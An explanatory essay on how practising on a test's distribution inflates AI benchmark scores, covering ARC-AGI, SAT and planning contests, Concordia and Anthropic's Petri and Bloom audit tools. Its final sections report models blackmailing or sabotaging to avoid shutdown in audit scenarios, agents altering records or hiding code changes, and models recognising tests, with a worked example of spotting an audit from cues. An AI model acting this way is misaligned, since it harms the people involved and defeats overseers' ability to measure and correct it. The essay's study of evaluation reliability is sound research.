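Tests from outside the library avoid the problem of a shared answer format. After training on Reasoning Gym's maths generators, the Qwen model gained 0.5 points on GSM8K and 9.7 on MATH, a harder set of problems. A Llama model of similar size gained 0.5 and 1.1 after the same training. The standard errors are about 1.2 points for GSM8K and 0.7 for MATH, so only the Qwen model's gain on MATH is clearly more than noise.

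| What the model practised | Gain on new items of the practised kind | Gain on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Arena data, 70 per cent of the mixture (Singh and colleagues) | 26 points | −1 (MMLU) |
| Easy logic puzzles (Sun and colleagues) | 61 | 53 (harder puzzles) |
| Easy geometry (Sun and colleagues) | 31 | 8 (harder geometry) |
| Matrix rank (Sun and colleagues) | 56 | −30 (problems needing a different method) |
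| One extra condition (Mirzadeh and colleagues) | Slight gain | Loss (two extra conditions) |
| Maths generators (Stojanovski and colleagues) | Only training rewards reported | 0.5 (GSM8K); 1.1 and 9.7 (MATH) |

In the three rows from *OMEGA*, the gain on other tasks ranges from 87 per cent of the gain on practised tasks to below zero. A tester therefore can't correct for practice by deducting a standard percentage from every score. The worst-case bound from the total variation distance between G and T still holds, but it doesn't predict which of these results a tester will get.

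### Matching the test without copying it

Developers now train on generated tasks on a large scale. *RLVE* (2025) presents 400 generated environments for training. One teaches a model to sort a list by reasoning, although an ordinary program could do that faster and more reliably. The designers hope the reasoning will carry over to other work, a kind of transfer that *OMEGA* found only in some cases.

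A developer can also tune a model to a test's distribution without training on any test items, by using the test to choose ordinary documents for training. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark examples. Comparing every document with every example would take too long, so the researchers train a small, fast classifier to predict which documents would rank in the top tenth. They then train on the highest-scoring tenth of the text, measured by length.

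As with the Korean dialect tests, a search for leaked items is not designed to detect training on the test distribution. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a thorough search of a training set for agents that work at a computer's command line. The developers compared all 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with similar meaning. Such a search can find a copied or reworded item, but a new task of the same general type as those in the test would normally pass.

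### Giving every model the same practice

Testers can also give every model such preparation instead of trying to prevent it. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" for any practice that applies knowledge of a test's tasks during training, such as including more multiple-choice questions in the training data because popular tests use that format. They don't consider this malpractice, as they do training on the test items, but it distorts comparisons because some models have had more of it than others.

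Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues adjust for this by training every model on the same task data before testing it. Without the adjustment, newer models scored higher on MMLU than older models trained with the same amount of computing power. The adjustment put old and new models on the same curve of score against computing power, which showed that the newer models' apparent advantage on this test had come from better preparation for its type of question. It also largely removed cases of "emergence", in which an ability seems to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size, because accuracy now began to rise in much smaller models.

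In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) turned the adjustment into a general method. They trained each model on a benchmark's training set, then scored it on the test set. They wanted to explain why benchmarks that should measure similar skills rank models differently, and they applied the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks.

The rankings then agreed much better. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings, rose from an average of 0.52 to 0.76 across pairs of benchmarks. Assuming no ties, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order, (1 + tau) / 2, rose from 76 to 88 per cent, so equal practice halved the disagreements.

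The method needs a training set for each benchmark. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version that works without one and adapts each model at test time. It made the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another maths benchmark, much more similar. The researchers also checked the results on held-out items, in case the models had overfitted to the test.

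Tuning every model equally before a test may also improve developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* analyses benchmarks as games between developers and proves that current ones have no Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no developer can do better by changing strategy alone. If the tester tunes every model equally first, then under mild conditions there is exactly one equilibrium, and it ranks the models by their underlying quality. Intuitively, a developer gains less from preparing its model privately if the tester will prepare every model anyway.

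Suppose one buying agent has practised on the market simulator and scores 85, while another hasn't and scores 78. The tester then trains both on 10,000 practice markets, and the first scores 86 and the second 90. A company that plans to train the agent it buys should choose the second, but a customer who will use the agent as released may be better off with the first. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt accept this limit of their method. They recommend it for measuring what a model can achieve after adaptation, and direct testing for measuring performance at release.

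Equal practice also doesn't close the coverage gap. Practising on 10,000 markets in which honest sellers never join a cartel may teach both agents to stop comparing prices, which would inflate both scores. Agreement between benchmarks doesn't rule this out, because the benchmarks may share a gap. The method improves comparisons between models but doesn't establish how well any of them performs in use, which is Talwar's distinction between benchmarking and evaluation. Equal practice is also unsuitable for a safety audit of a finished system, because extra training would change the behaviour the auditor wants to examine.

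A tester can use the method on closed models only if the companies cooperate, because each model has to be trained. Training 61 models once for each of 24 benchmarks takes 1,464 runs. But the tester then has to keep only the scored items secret, not the kind of task.

### Why these experiments say little about secrecy

New problems lowered scores by at most 8 points in the GSM1k study, while training on a distribution raised scores on new items by 26 to 61 points in the Arena, logic, geometry and matrix experiments. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the GSM1k study tested finished models, many of which already did well, and the training experiments used small models that started with low scores. But the figures do show that training on a distribution can raise scores a lot even when the test items are new.

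None of these experiments measured the effect of hiding a generator. The researchers varied the training data and used a script to train the models. A real developer without access to Arena data could buy or write similar prompts, so hiding the data might reduce the gain by much less than 26 points. Developers who have the data could also use it in ways the script didn't, such as studying which answers win votes.

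To measure the effect of secrecy, researchers would have to give two groups of developers the same goal and budget, but give only one group the generator. They would then measure the gap between each system's score on new test items and its performance in realistic use, and calculate how much larger the average gap is in the group with the generator. If secrecy changes the gap by 5 points on average, and the gap varies between teams with a standard deviation of 10 points, they would need about 63 teams in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They would also need a good measure of performance in use, which the maths and puzzle studies lack.

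AI research agents could make such an experiment affordable. Bertran and colleagues have already used agents as developers and varied whether they saw the validation examples or only the scores. The same design would work with a generator instead of examples. Researchers can also restart an agent without its memory and run it again under the other condition, whereas people can't forget a generator they have seen.

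## The ARC-AGI benchmarks, which first hid the tasks and then changed their distribution

The AI researcher François Chollet started the ARC-AGI benchmarks in 2019, and the ARC Prize foundation now runs them. Their designers changed what they hid for their own reasons, which gives outsiders a natural experiment on secrecy with results to compare before and after. In ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), the scored tasks were hidden but resembled the public ones. In ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026), the designers deliberately made the hidden tasks unlike the public ones. Developers could therefore learn a lot about the test distribution G from public examples in the first two versions, and much less in the third.

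### Hidden puzzles that resembled the public ones

An ARC task is a puzzle about coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, usually three, and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. In a simple made-up example, the first grid of each pair contains several outlined boxes, and in the second grid the largest box is filled with red.

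People wrote all the tasks by hand and gave each one a different rule, so that nobody could prepare for a particular task. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the tasks require only simple arithmetic and ideas that children usually have by the age of four, such as what counts as an object.

The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes 1,120 public tasks and two hidden sets of 120 tasks each. The *semi-private* set provides live scores during contests and the scores of commercial models. Companies may have retained copies of these tasks from earlier tests of their models. ARC Prize uses the *private* set to decide the contests and doesn't show it to third parties. Another 120 tasks, which are among the public ones, form an evaluation set. ARC Prize calibrated all three sets by requiring that at least two people solve each task within two attempts, so a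 developer could use the public evaluation tasks to estimate a hidden score.

Hiding the tasks kept the test difficult for several years. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and the best contest score in 2024 was still only 53.5 per cent (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The winning 2020 program searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Its author had not seen the hidden tasks but could choose operations that suited this type of puzzle, so knowing the distribution was useful from the start.

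### Practising on millions of similar puzzles

Language models that reason step by step made it possible to exploit the distribution on a much larger scale. The ARC Prize Foundation describes a simple method:

1. The developer asks a model to write new puzzles like the public ones.
2. The model tries to solve them.
3. A program checks the solutions.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct solutions, and then starts again.

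Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles. The model will then have practised something close to most of the hidden tasks without having seen any of them. The foundation calls this a form of overfitting. Whether it is distribution-level tuning depends on how much the model's general reasoning, which the puzzles are supposed to measure, also improves.

Giving every task a unique rule does not prevent this, because a new rule can still consist of familiar parts, such as counting objects, reflecting a shape or filling an area. If each rule appears in only one public task, Good's formula gives a 100 per cent chance that the next task will have a new rule. But a developer who sorts the tasks by part will probably find that 1,120 examples cover most of the parts.

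NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, won the 2025 contest and relied heavily on synthetic puzzles. It scored 24.03 per cent on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks with a fairly small model of 4 billion parameters. The next two teams scored 16.53 and 12.64 per cent. The runners-up, the ARChitects (2025), also attributed part of their progress to more training data, including the ARC-Heavy collection.

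It is hard to tell how much the synthetic puzzles contributed. NVARC also built on the ARChitects' 2024 entry and used test-time training, in which a program trains on the worked examples of each hidden puzzle before answering it. CompressARC, a program that learned only from the puzzle it was solving, solved about 4 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. NVARC scored 20 points higher, a difference too large to be luck, but the two systems differ in much more than practice. NVARC still left three-quarters of the tasks unsolved, so practice had its limits, at least for a small model run at about 20 cents per puzzle.

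ARC Prize's evidence on commercial models is a remark in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gives models the grids as numbers from 0 to 9, and its prompt mentions neither ARC nor colours. The model's reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the colours ARC uses for those numbers. Picking two different colours at random from ARC's ten would match both numbers only once in 90 tries on average.

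Gemini's training data must therefore have included ARC material, but that doesn't prove that anyone trained it on generated puzzles. The public tasks had been online since 2019, and the model could have learned the colour code from ordinary web pages. ARC Prize had earlier made a similar point about OpenAI's o3. OpenAI said it had trained a preview version on 75 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. The released version was not trained directly on the dataset, but ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure was likely.

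Chollet and colleagues believe that familiarity with ARC helps current models, but they say they cannot tell how much it helps or whether the developers intended it. They also regard the models' ability to adapt to somewhat unfamiliar tasks as real progress. Their explanation for the high scores is plausible, but they did not test it. One test would be to train two copies of a model, one with generated puzzles and one without, and compare their scores on the hidden tasks.

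### Hidden games that differ from the public ones

The ARC Prize Foundation concluded that future private tests would have to differ from what their designers publish. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. An agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. It gets no instructions, so it has to find out what the controls do and how to win. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the agent has learned.

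ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones. That is more than four hidden games for every public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about nine public tasks for every private one. The public games in ARC-AGI-3 are easier than the hidden ones and share few mechanics with them.

The games also have to differ from each other. To check this, the designers tried to write a single program that solved two games, and they considered the games too similar if that program was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Ten members of the public then tried each game, and at least two of them had to complete it on first contact.

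This is stricter than the secret method of Whiteson and colleagues, which would have given developers a sample from G. Here developers get a sample from a different distribution, so Good's formula no longer applies. A developer could produce a million variations on the public games without covering the mechanics of the hidden ones.

Honest developers are also worse off, because they can no longer use the public games to judge how well they are doing. ARC Prize's post on the prizes awarded midway through the 2026 contest notes that one winner had found local checks on the public games to be an unreliable guide to the leaderboard (ARC Prize, 2026).

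The new distribution isn't completely secret either. The foundation has published the size of the grid, the controls, the scoring rule and its principles for designing games. A developer can use these details to generate similar games and train on them. The foundation calls this "domain-specific overfitting" and intends to discount it as far as possible by reporting scores only for models without special preparation. But it can control only the software it uses to run a model, not how the developer trained it.

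### Why the low launch scores are hard to interpret

By March 2026, leading systems had effectively saturated ARC-AGI-1 and 2, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. On the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3, the best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. The gap might mean that the models had only been good at familiar puzzles and did badly on the hidden games because those were unfamiliar.

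However, the designers had changed several other things at the same time. A game requires exploration and a long memory, whereas a puzzle presents all the information at once. The scoring is also much harsher. For each level that the agent completes,

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

where the human figure is roughly the median among testers who completed the level, and the ratio cannot count as more than 1.15. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25 per cent. Official runs stop at five times the human number, where the score would be about 4 per cent. A score below 1 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the agent completed fewer than 1 per cent of the levels. Even people do less well than one might expect: OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average human tester at 48 per cent on the public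 games.

A cleaner experiment would have kept ARC-AGI-2's puzzles and scoring and changed only how much the hidden rules differed from the public ones.

### How much depends on the harness

*Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) reports that the best verified score was still only 1.5 per cent at the end of June. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent. OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that a model able to solve open problems in mathematics did so badly at simple games, and they examined the *harness*, the software that passes information between the model and the game.

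They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The model still had brief notes and past moves, but the harness deleted the oldest of these once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

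By September, ARC Prize was publishing results for two harnesses. With the *Standard* harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The *Provider Adapter* preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the semi-private games with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the adapter. Its score with the Standard harness rose from 38.6 per cent at medium reasoning effort to 62.7 at the maximum, while its score with the adapter was at least 98.4 per cent at every level from medium up.

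The choice of harness affects comparisons between models too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports December results in which GPT-6.2 Astra beat Google's Gemini 4 Argon by 70.3 to 49.8 per cent with the Standard harness, but only by 100 to 97.5 per cent with the adapter. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest Standard score, 81.2 per cent.

Neither of ARC Prize's harnesses contains strategies for the games, so tuning the harness to the test does not explain the better scores with the adapter. But those better scores do mean that a model with a low Standard score may either be unable to learn an unfamiliar game or learn it and then forget. The launch scores could reflect either problem, so they are weak evidence that models failed because the hidden games were unlike the puzzles they had practised on.

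### The same system on public and hidden games

A better comparison uses the same model and harness on both sets of games. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 per cent on the public games and 7.78 per cent on the semi-private ones. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites both figures.

The difference of about 5.5 points is consistent with some tuning to the public games, which had been available for months when OpenAI released Sol. But the public games are also easier by design. Each set has few games, and if they were random draws from two larger collections, the standard error of the difference could be as high as 7.7 points. Separating tuning from difficulty would require the same two scores for a model that finished training before the public games appeared. If that model's scores differed by as much,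 difficulty would explain the gap.

| Model and harness | Public games | Semi-private games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, official harness (March) | – | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, official harness (July) | 13.3 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning kept and condensed (OpenAI) | 38.3 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Schema harness (Zeng and colleagues) | 95.4 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness (September) | – | 62.7 |
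| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter (September) | – | 99.9 |

Zeng and colleagues got much higher scores from the same model with a harness called Schema, which has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game and use it to plan. Sol scored 95.35 per cent on the public games, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored almost 99 per cent. The researchers reran any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which raises the average somewhat. The difference between Sol's 95.35 per cent and its 7.78 per cent does not show the effect of secrecy, because both the harness and the games changed.

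In Rodionov's (2026) *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Sol also completed every public level and scored about 99 per cent. He concludes only that the public set is saturated, since Sol came out after the games and he did not test it on hidden ones. The ARC Prize Foundation doesn't accept public scores as a measure of progress. To show why, it released an extreme example of item-level tuning, a program that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves.

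Before the launch, the foundation tested more directly whether preparation carries over. It hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then ran the harnesses on the full public set, most of which the researchers had not seen. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, TR87. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0 with and without the harness.

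The foundation calls this clear evidence that success on seen games doesn't carry over to unseen ones. However, neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games it lists as the researchers' targets, so the harness seems to have worked on one unfamiliar game and failed on another. That would resemble the uneven transfer in the training experiments on generated problems.

### What a near-perfect hidden score could mean

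Astra's 99.9 per cent rules out simple memorisation of the public games. It could still come from leaked hidden games, from familiarity with this kind of game or from a general ability to learn new things.

ARC Prize will leave out important models rather than risk leaking its secret games through company interfaces. In June 2026 it decided not to run Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because of the data-retention terms. The model therefore had no official score, although Zeng and colleagues could use it on the public games. By December, ARC Prize was reporting a score for the model's successor, Fable 5.2.

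A leak probably doesn't explain most of Astra's score. A model that had memorised the winning moves would have little use for its earlier reasoning, so it would do well with either harness. Astra scored 37 points higher with the harness that let it keep that reasoning, which suggests that it was working the games out as it played. This doesn't rule out a partial leak, such as one that revealed a few mechanics but left the model to work out the rest.

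The number of actions could provide a further check. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. People have to explore a new game before they can play it well, and the foundation's designers also estimate the minimum number of actions needed by someone who already knows the rules. If Astra came close to that minimum from the first level on, it probably knew something about the games in advance. If it explored first, but more efficiently than people, that would support the view that it learned the rules while playing.

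Contest entries are less exposed to such leaks because they run offline and ARC Prize scores them on the private sets. In December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25 per cent, compared with NVARC's 24.03 per cent the year before. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that Chen's score came from hidden tasks. Four teams passed 85 per cent. The team Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 per cent.

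Since the ARC-AGI-2 tasks stayed hidden, Chen's score is good evidence of skill at new puzzles of the same kind, but it doesn't show how far that skill extends beyond them. Another result suggests that the skill need not extend very far. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard. Such a small model can hardly have much general knowledge, yet it scored higher than the previous year's winner did on the private set. Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and adaptation during the test. The winners had to release their solutions, so researchers can now retrain them without synthetic puzzles and measure how much the scores drop, but they can't do this with the commercial models.

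The ARC-AGI-3 contest is more informative about familiarity, because the private games are unlike the public ones and ARC Prize describes the competing systems as "purpose-built". Tufa Labs prepared for this particular test, under tight limits on computing, and scored higher than GPT-6 Astra had with the Standard harness in September. So a system prepared for the format can score well even when the hidden games have different mechanics, though the preparation may not have been the main reason for the score. When Tufa Labs led the contest in June, the team reported that its gains had come from better underlying models and from letting them see images of the game, and that hand-made tools had made the results worse.

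Some evidence also points to general ability. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. The designers hoped to measure this approach, and a model could use it in many other settings. But a model could also have learned it by practising on thousands of generated games. It might then work only for small games on a grid, though the model's score on the hidden games would be the same.

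ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. A sharp drop in scores would fit the view that models had become familiar with the games, but it could equally mean that the new tasks are harder. To tell these explanations apart, the foundation could add hidden games that look and work quite differently, with other controls and no grid, but that people find just as easy. It already tests its games on members of the public, so it could check that the difficulty matches. A model that has mainly practised the format should do worse on the added games than on the others, while a model that can learn new games in general should do about as well on both.

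## Contests and AI safety audits with published generators

ARC Prize made its hidden games unlike the public ones because developers had practised on similar puzzles. Organisers of other tests have kept their generators public and withheld only the seed or the finished items, and some withhold nothing. Their results should show whether a known generator usually spoils a test.

### Random logic puzzles

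The SAT Competition ranks programs that solve logic puzzles. Each puzzle is a formula made of *clauses*, which are conditions on true-or-false variables. A program has to find values that satisfy every clause, or prove that none exist. Engineers use such programs to check chip designs, and the main track takes its formulas from applications like this. The random track used formulas that a generator built at random.

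The SAT Competition's 2011 guidelines give the example of random 3-SAT, in which every clause involves three variables. The generator takes the number of variables, the number of clauses and a random seed. With 200 variables there are about 10.5 million possible clauses, and a hard formula contains roughly 850 of them, so nobody could memorise all the formulas. Knowing the settings is still useful, because a formula with few clauses per variable nearly always has a solution and one with many almost never does. The hardest formulas have about 4.3 clauses per variable.

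The 2009 SAT Competition followed guidelines that the computer scientist Oliver Kullmann had published for the 2005 contest. The organisers generated 100 medium-sized formulas for each combination of clause length, number of variables and number of clauses per variable. Anyone could generate formulas of the same kind, so entrants lacked only the specific formulas used for scoring. This prevents entrants from tuning their programs to those formulas, provided that the organisers generate them after the programs are final or keep them secret until then.

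The organisers sorted these formulas with gNovelty+, which had won the 2007 prize for random formulas with solutions. Formulas that gNovelty+ solved, usually within seconds, went into the satisfiable group. The group therefore left out any satisfiable formula that gNovelty+ did not solve, which probably favoured new programs with similar strengths. Outsiders can notice this gap in coverage only because the organisers described their procedure.

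Different kinds of program do well on the two tracks. *Conflict-driven* programs set variables one at a time and learn a new clause from each dead end. *Local search* programs guess all the values at once, then change them one by one. According to *Prioritized Unit Propagation with Periodic Resetting is (Almost) All You Need* (2019), conflict-driven programs dominate the top of the main track, while local search does well on random formulas.

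The split is not complete. In the 2018 SAT Competition, Sparrow2Riss won the random track. It combines local search with a conflict-driven program, and versions of the conflict-driven program Glucose came second and third. None of the three won a medal in the main track. The rules of the random track also favoured local search. Local search cannot prove that a formula has no solution, but this didn't matter because the competition described the track as being for programs good at satisfiable random formulas.

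The random track is meant to find the best program for random formulas, so specialising in them is not overfitting. The ranking would mislead only someone who used it to choose a program for chip designs. The contest guards against that mistake by ranking the tracks separately, which requires no secrecy.

The SAT Competition's main track has no single generator that an entrant could practise on. Under the rules in the competition's *Benchmarks*, each team must submit 20 new formulas. At least ten must take MiniSat, an older program, more than a minute to solve, but be solvable by the team's own program within an hour. In 2020 the main track had 300 new formulas and 100 old ones, according to the SAT Competition. A team's own 20 formulas could make up at most 5 per cent of a test that size, so each team would know a little of the test distribution in advance, but not all of it.

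### Practising after the code is final

The International Planning Competition is for programs that work out a sequence of actions to reach a goal, such as pushing boxes into place in the puzzle game Sokoban. In its learning track, which first ran in 2008, entrants submitted their programs before the organisers revealed the families of problems, and could not change the code or settings after that. The programs then practised on examples from each family and tried to solve new problems from the same families.

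This arrangement hides the problem family from the developer but not from the system. If a program improves, it must have learned from the examples, because its developer had no chance to build in the answer. In 2008 no learning program beat the best ordinary planners across all the families, so even unrestricted practice did not guarantee a high score. The market tester could likewise have the developer finalise the buying agent before giving it 10,000 practice markets. An agent that cannot learn would gain nothing from them, and the developer could not exploit the simulator's gaps by hand.

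### Agent contests with withheld scenarios

Organisers of the Reinforcement Learning Competition also wanted to reward learning over tuning. *Report on the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition* (Whiteson, Tanner and White, 2010) describes a fundamental redesign of the tests in six types of task. Earlier contests had not systematically encouraged robust methods. The organisers now scored agents on environments that entrants had not practised on, an approach close to the secret method in theory. The contest could not measure the benefit of secrecy because all entrants competed under the same conditions.

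The 2024 Concordia Contest applied a similar idea to language-model agents that must cooperate. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25 teams submitted final agents. Teams wrote the software around a language model, and the organisers ran every agent on the same small model so that no team could gain an advantage by paying for a better one. The scenarios came from five families: haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends, deciding whether to strike, forming an alliance between villages, and a reality show based on games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

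For two months, teams could submit an agent once a day and see its score on public scenarios. The organisers then tested the final agents on 14 withheld scenarios from the same five families, which differed from the public ones in time, place, number of players and the other characters' strategies. Teams therefore knew the kinds of game and what the organisers wanted to reward, but not the particular settings or partners.

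Several teams reported that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the withheld ones. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have overfitted to particular scenarios. But the characters in the public scenarios were inclined to cooperate, while some in the withheld ones were not, so even an untuned agent might have scored lower on the withheld scenarios. A cleaner check would compare the public and withheld scores of the contest's baseline agent, which no team had tuned. If its score fell as much as the others' did, the withheld scenarios were simply harder.

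The average agent scored 0.43 on the withheld scenarios, on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents did clearly better than the baseline. These five and the baseline then played a final round with each other instead of with the organisers' characters. in2ai_megamind had come first on the withheld scenarios, 24 rating points ahead of taehun_cgcal in fourth place. In the final, taehun_cgcal won and in2ai_megamind came last, 128 points behind it and also behind the baseline, which had been 16th in the first round. By the usual formula for such ratings, in2ai_megamind's expected share of wins against taehun_cgcal fell from 53 to 32 per cent.

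Chance may explain part of this reversal, since the final had only six agents. The change of partners is the other likely cause, and a tester can change partners without hiding the rules of the game. The market tester could publish the whole simulator and let other developers' agents act as the sellers on test day. No developer could practise against all of them in advance, and the tester would not have to invent the sellers' strategies.

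### Petri and Bloom

Safety auditors want to know whether a model would deceive its users or sabotage their work if it had the chance. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that automates such audits. Anthropic describes a process with three stages:

1. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language.
2. A language model, the *auditor*, turns the description into a scenario. It plays the user, invents the tools that the tested model can call, and makes up their output. It can also go back to an earlier point and try something else.
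3. Another model reads the transcript and scores it for behaviours such as deception.

The first release included 111 of these descriptions, which the developers tried on 14 models. *Petri* lists deception of users and evasion of oversight among the results. By January 2026 there were 181 descriptions, according to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026). *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a companion tool that measures how often a model shows one chosen behaviour. A researcher supplies a configuration file defining the behaviour and, optionally, example transcripts. Language models then devise scenarios, act them out and score the results.

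Anthropic publishes Petri's descriptions and Bloom's configuration files. It calls both "seeds", but they are settings of the generator rather than random numbers. A developer can run the entire audit itself as often as it likes, and can know everything about it in advance except what the auditor will generate on a given run.

One argument for openness is that it helps replication. Gupta and colleagues ask researchers to cite every Bloom result with its configuration file, so that others can repeat the measurement with new scenarios. In their own experiments, results generally varied little between repeated runs. Anthropic also argues that fixed tests leak into training data and go out of date, whereas Bloom's first four tests took only a few days to create. The company invites outsiders to contribute descriptions to Petri, because a larger collection is more likely to reveal a failure that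 nobody has thought of. It has since handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a non-profit evaluator (Anthropic). This removes a conflict of interest, because Petri compares Anthropic's models with those of its competitors.

The test distribution depends on which model acts as the auditor as well as on the published configuration. When Gupta and colleagues asked different models to write politically sensitive questions, GPT-5's were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model a hidden tendency to grow more and more enthusiastic. With GPT-5 as the auditor, the model's score on a ten-point scale differed from a normal model's by only 1 point, compared with about 6 when other models ran the same scenarios. A tester could therefore easily change the distribution by choosing the auditor at the last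 minute, although scores from different auditors would be hard to compare.

### Training on scenarios that resemble the test

The obvious risk of a public generator is that a developer will produce thousands of similar scenarios and train a model to behave well in them. Anthropic did this with one of its own tests and later described the results. In the test, a model works as an assistant at a fictional company, learns that it will soon be shut down, and finds information it could use for blackmail. In related scenarios, it can sabotage a competing AI's research or frame someone for a crime.

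In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) generated tens of thousands of scenarios with a similar structure and trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on them. They also tried quite different training data, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The table shows how often each version misbehaved, averaged over the three types of test.

| Training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
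|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22 per cent |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15 per cent |
| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its values | about 30 million | about 3 per cent |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1 per cent |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1 per cent |

Training on similar scenarios almost eliminated misbehaviour in the tests but did not reduce it in automated audits that the researchers had kept out of training. Training on the advice data worked as well with about 1/28 as much text, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit. Kutasov and colleagues call training on the test's distribution risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer in general.

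This is strong evidence of distribution-level tuning, because the researchers started from the same model, varied the training data and measured behaviour both inside and outside the test distribution. The audits outside that distribution were also simulations, so the gap between the test and real use remains unknown. The company that trained the model had written the test, so keeping the generator secret from outsiders would not have prevented the tuning. A separate set of audits, which differed from the training scenarios, revealed the problem.

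Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were trained on such scenarios, and Kutasov and colleagues say that no other production model has been. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that the model took deceptive actions twice in about 52,000 runs of the expanded test. If those runs were independent draws, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of 0.6 percentage points. That margin would not apply to other situations, and Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in scenarios unlike those in training.

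When Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, it disclosed that during training the model sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in a test, mostly in environments about high-stakes ethical choices. One remark began "This is a test of whether I will". Anthropic published the scores anyway, but cautioned that the model's suspicion of being tested made its behaviour in realistic settings harder to predict.

With Haiku 4.5, Anthropic went further and withheld the full results. It explained in the system card, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that the model had often recognised all three types of scenario as tests. Anthropic expected that in many other cases the model recognised them without mentioning it. The suite consisted of many similar variants of three core scenarios, so thousands of runs provided much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated scenarios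 would have.

For later models, Anthropic dropped these training scenarios and used broader material, including documents about the values it wants Claude to have and stories about AIs that behave well. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail test. In the same article, researchers exploring new simulated workplaces still found agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. Those failures show that a good score on the blackmail test leaves much of an agent's behaviour unexamined, though they don't prove that anyone had tuned the agents to that test.

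### Recognising a test by its style

A model can do well in an audit because it recognises the audit, even if nobody trained it on similar scenarios. Suppose one task in 100 is an audit, and a convenient secret in an inbox appears in 60 per cent of audits but 1 per cent of real tasks. By Bayes' rule, a task with such a secret has a 38 per cent chance of being an audit. If the task also has an independent second clue with the same frequencies, such as an oddly careless user, the chance rises to 97 per cent.

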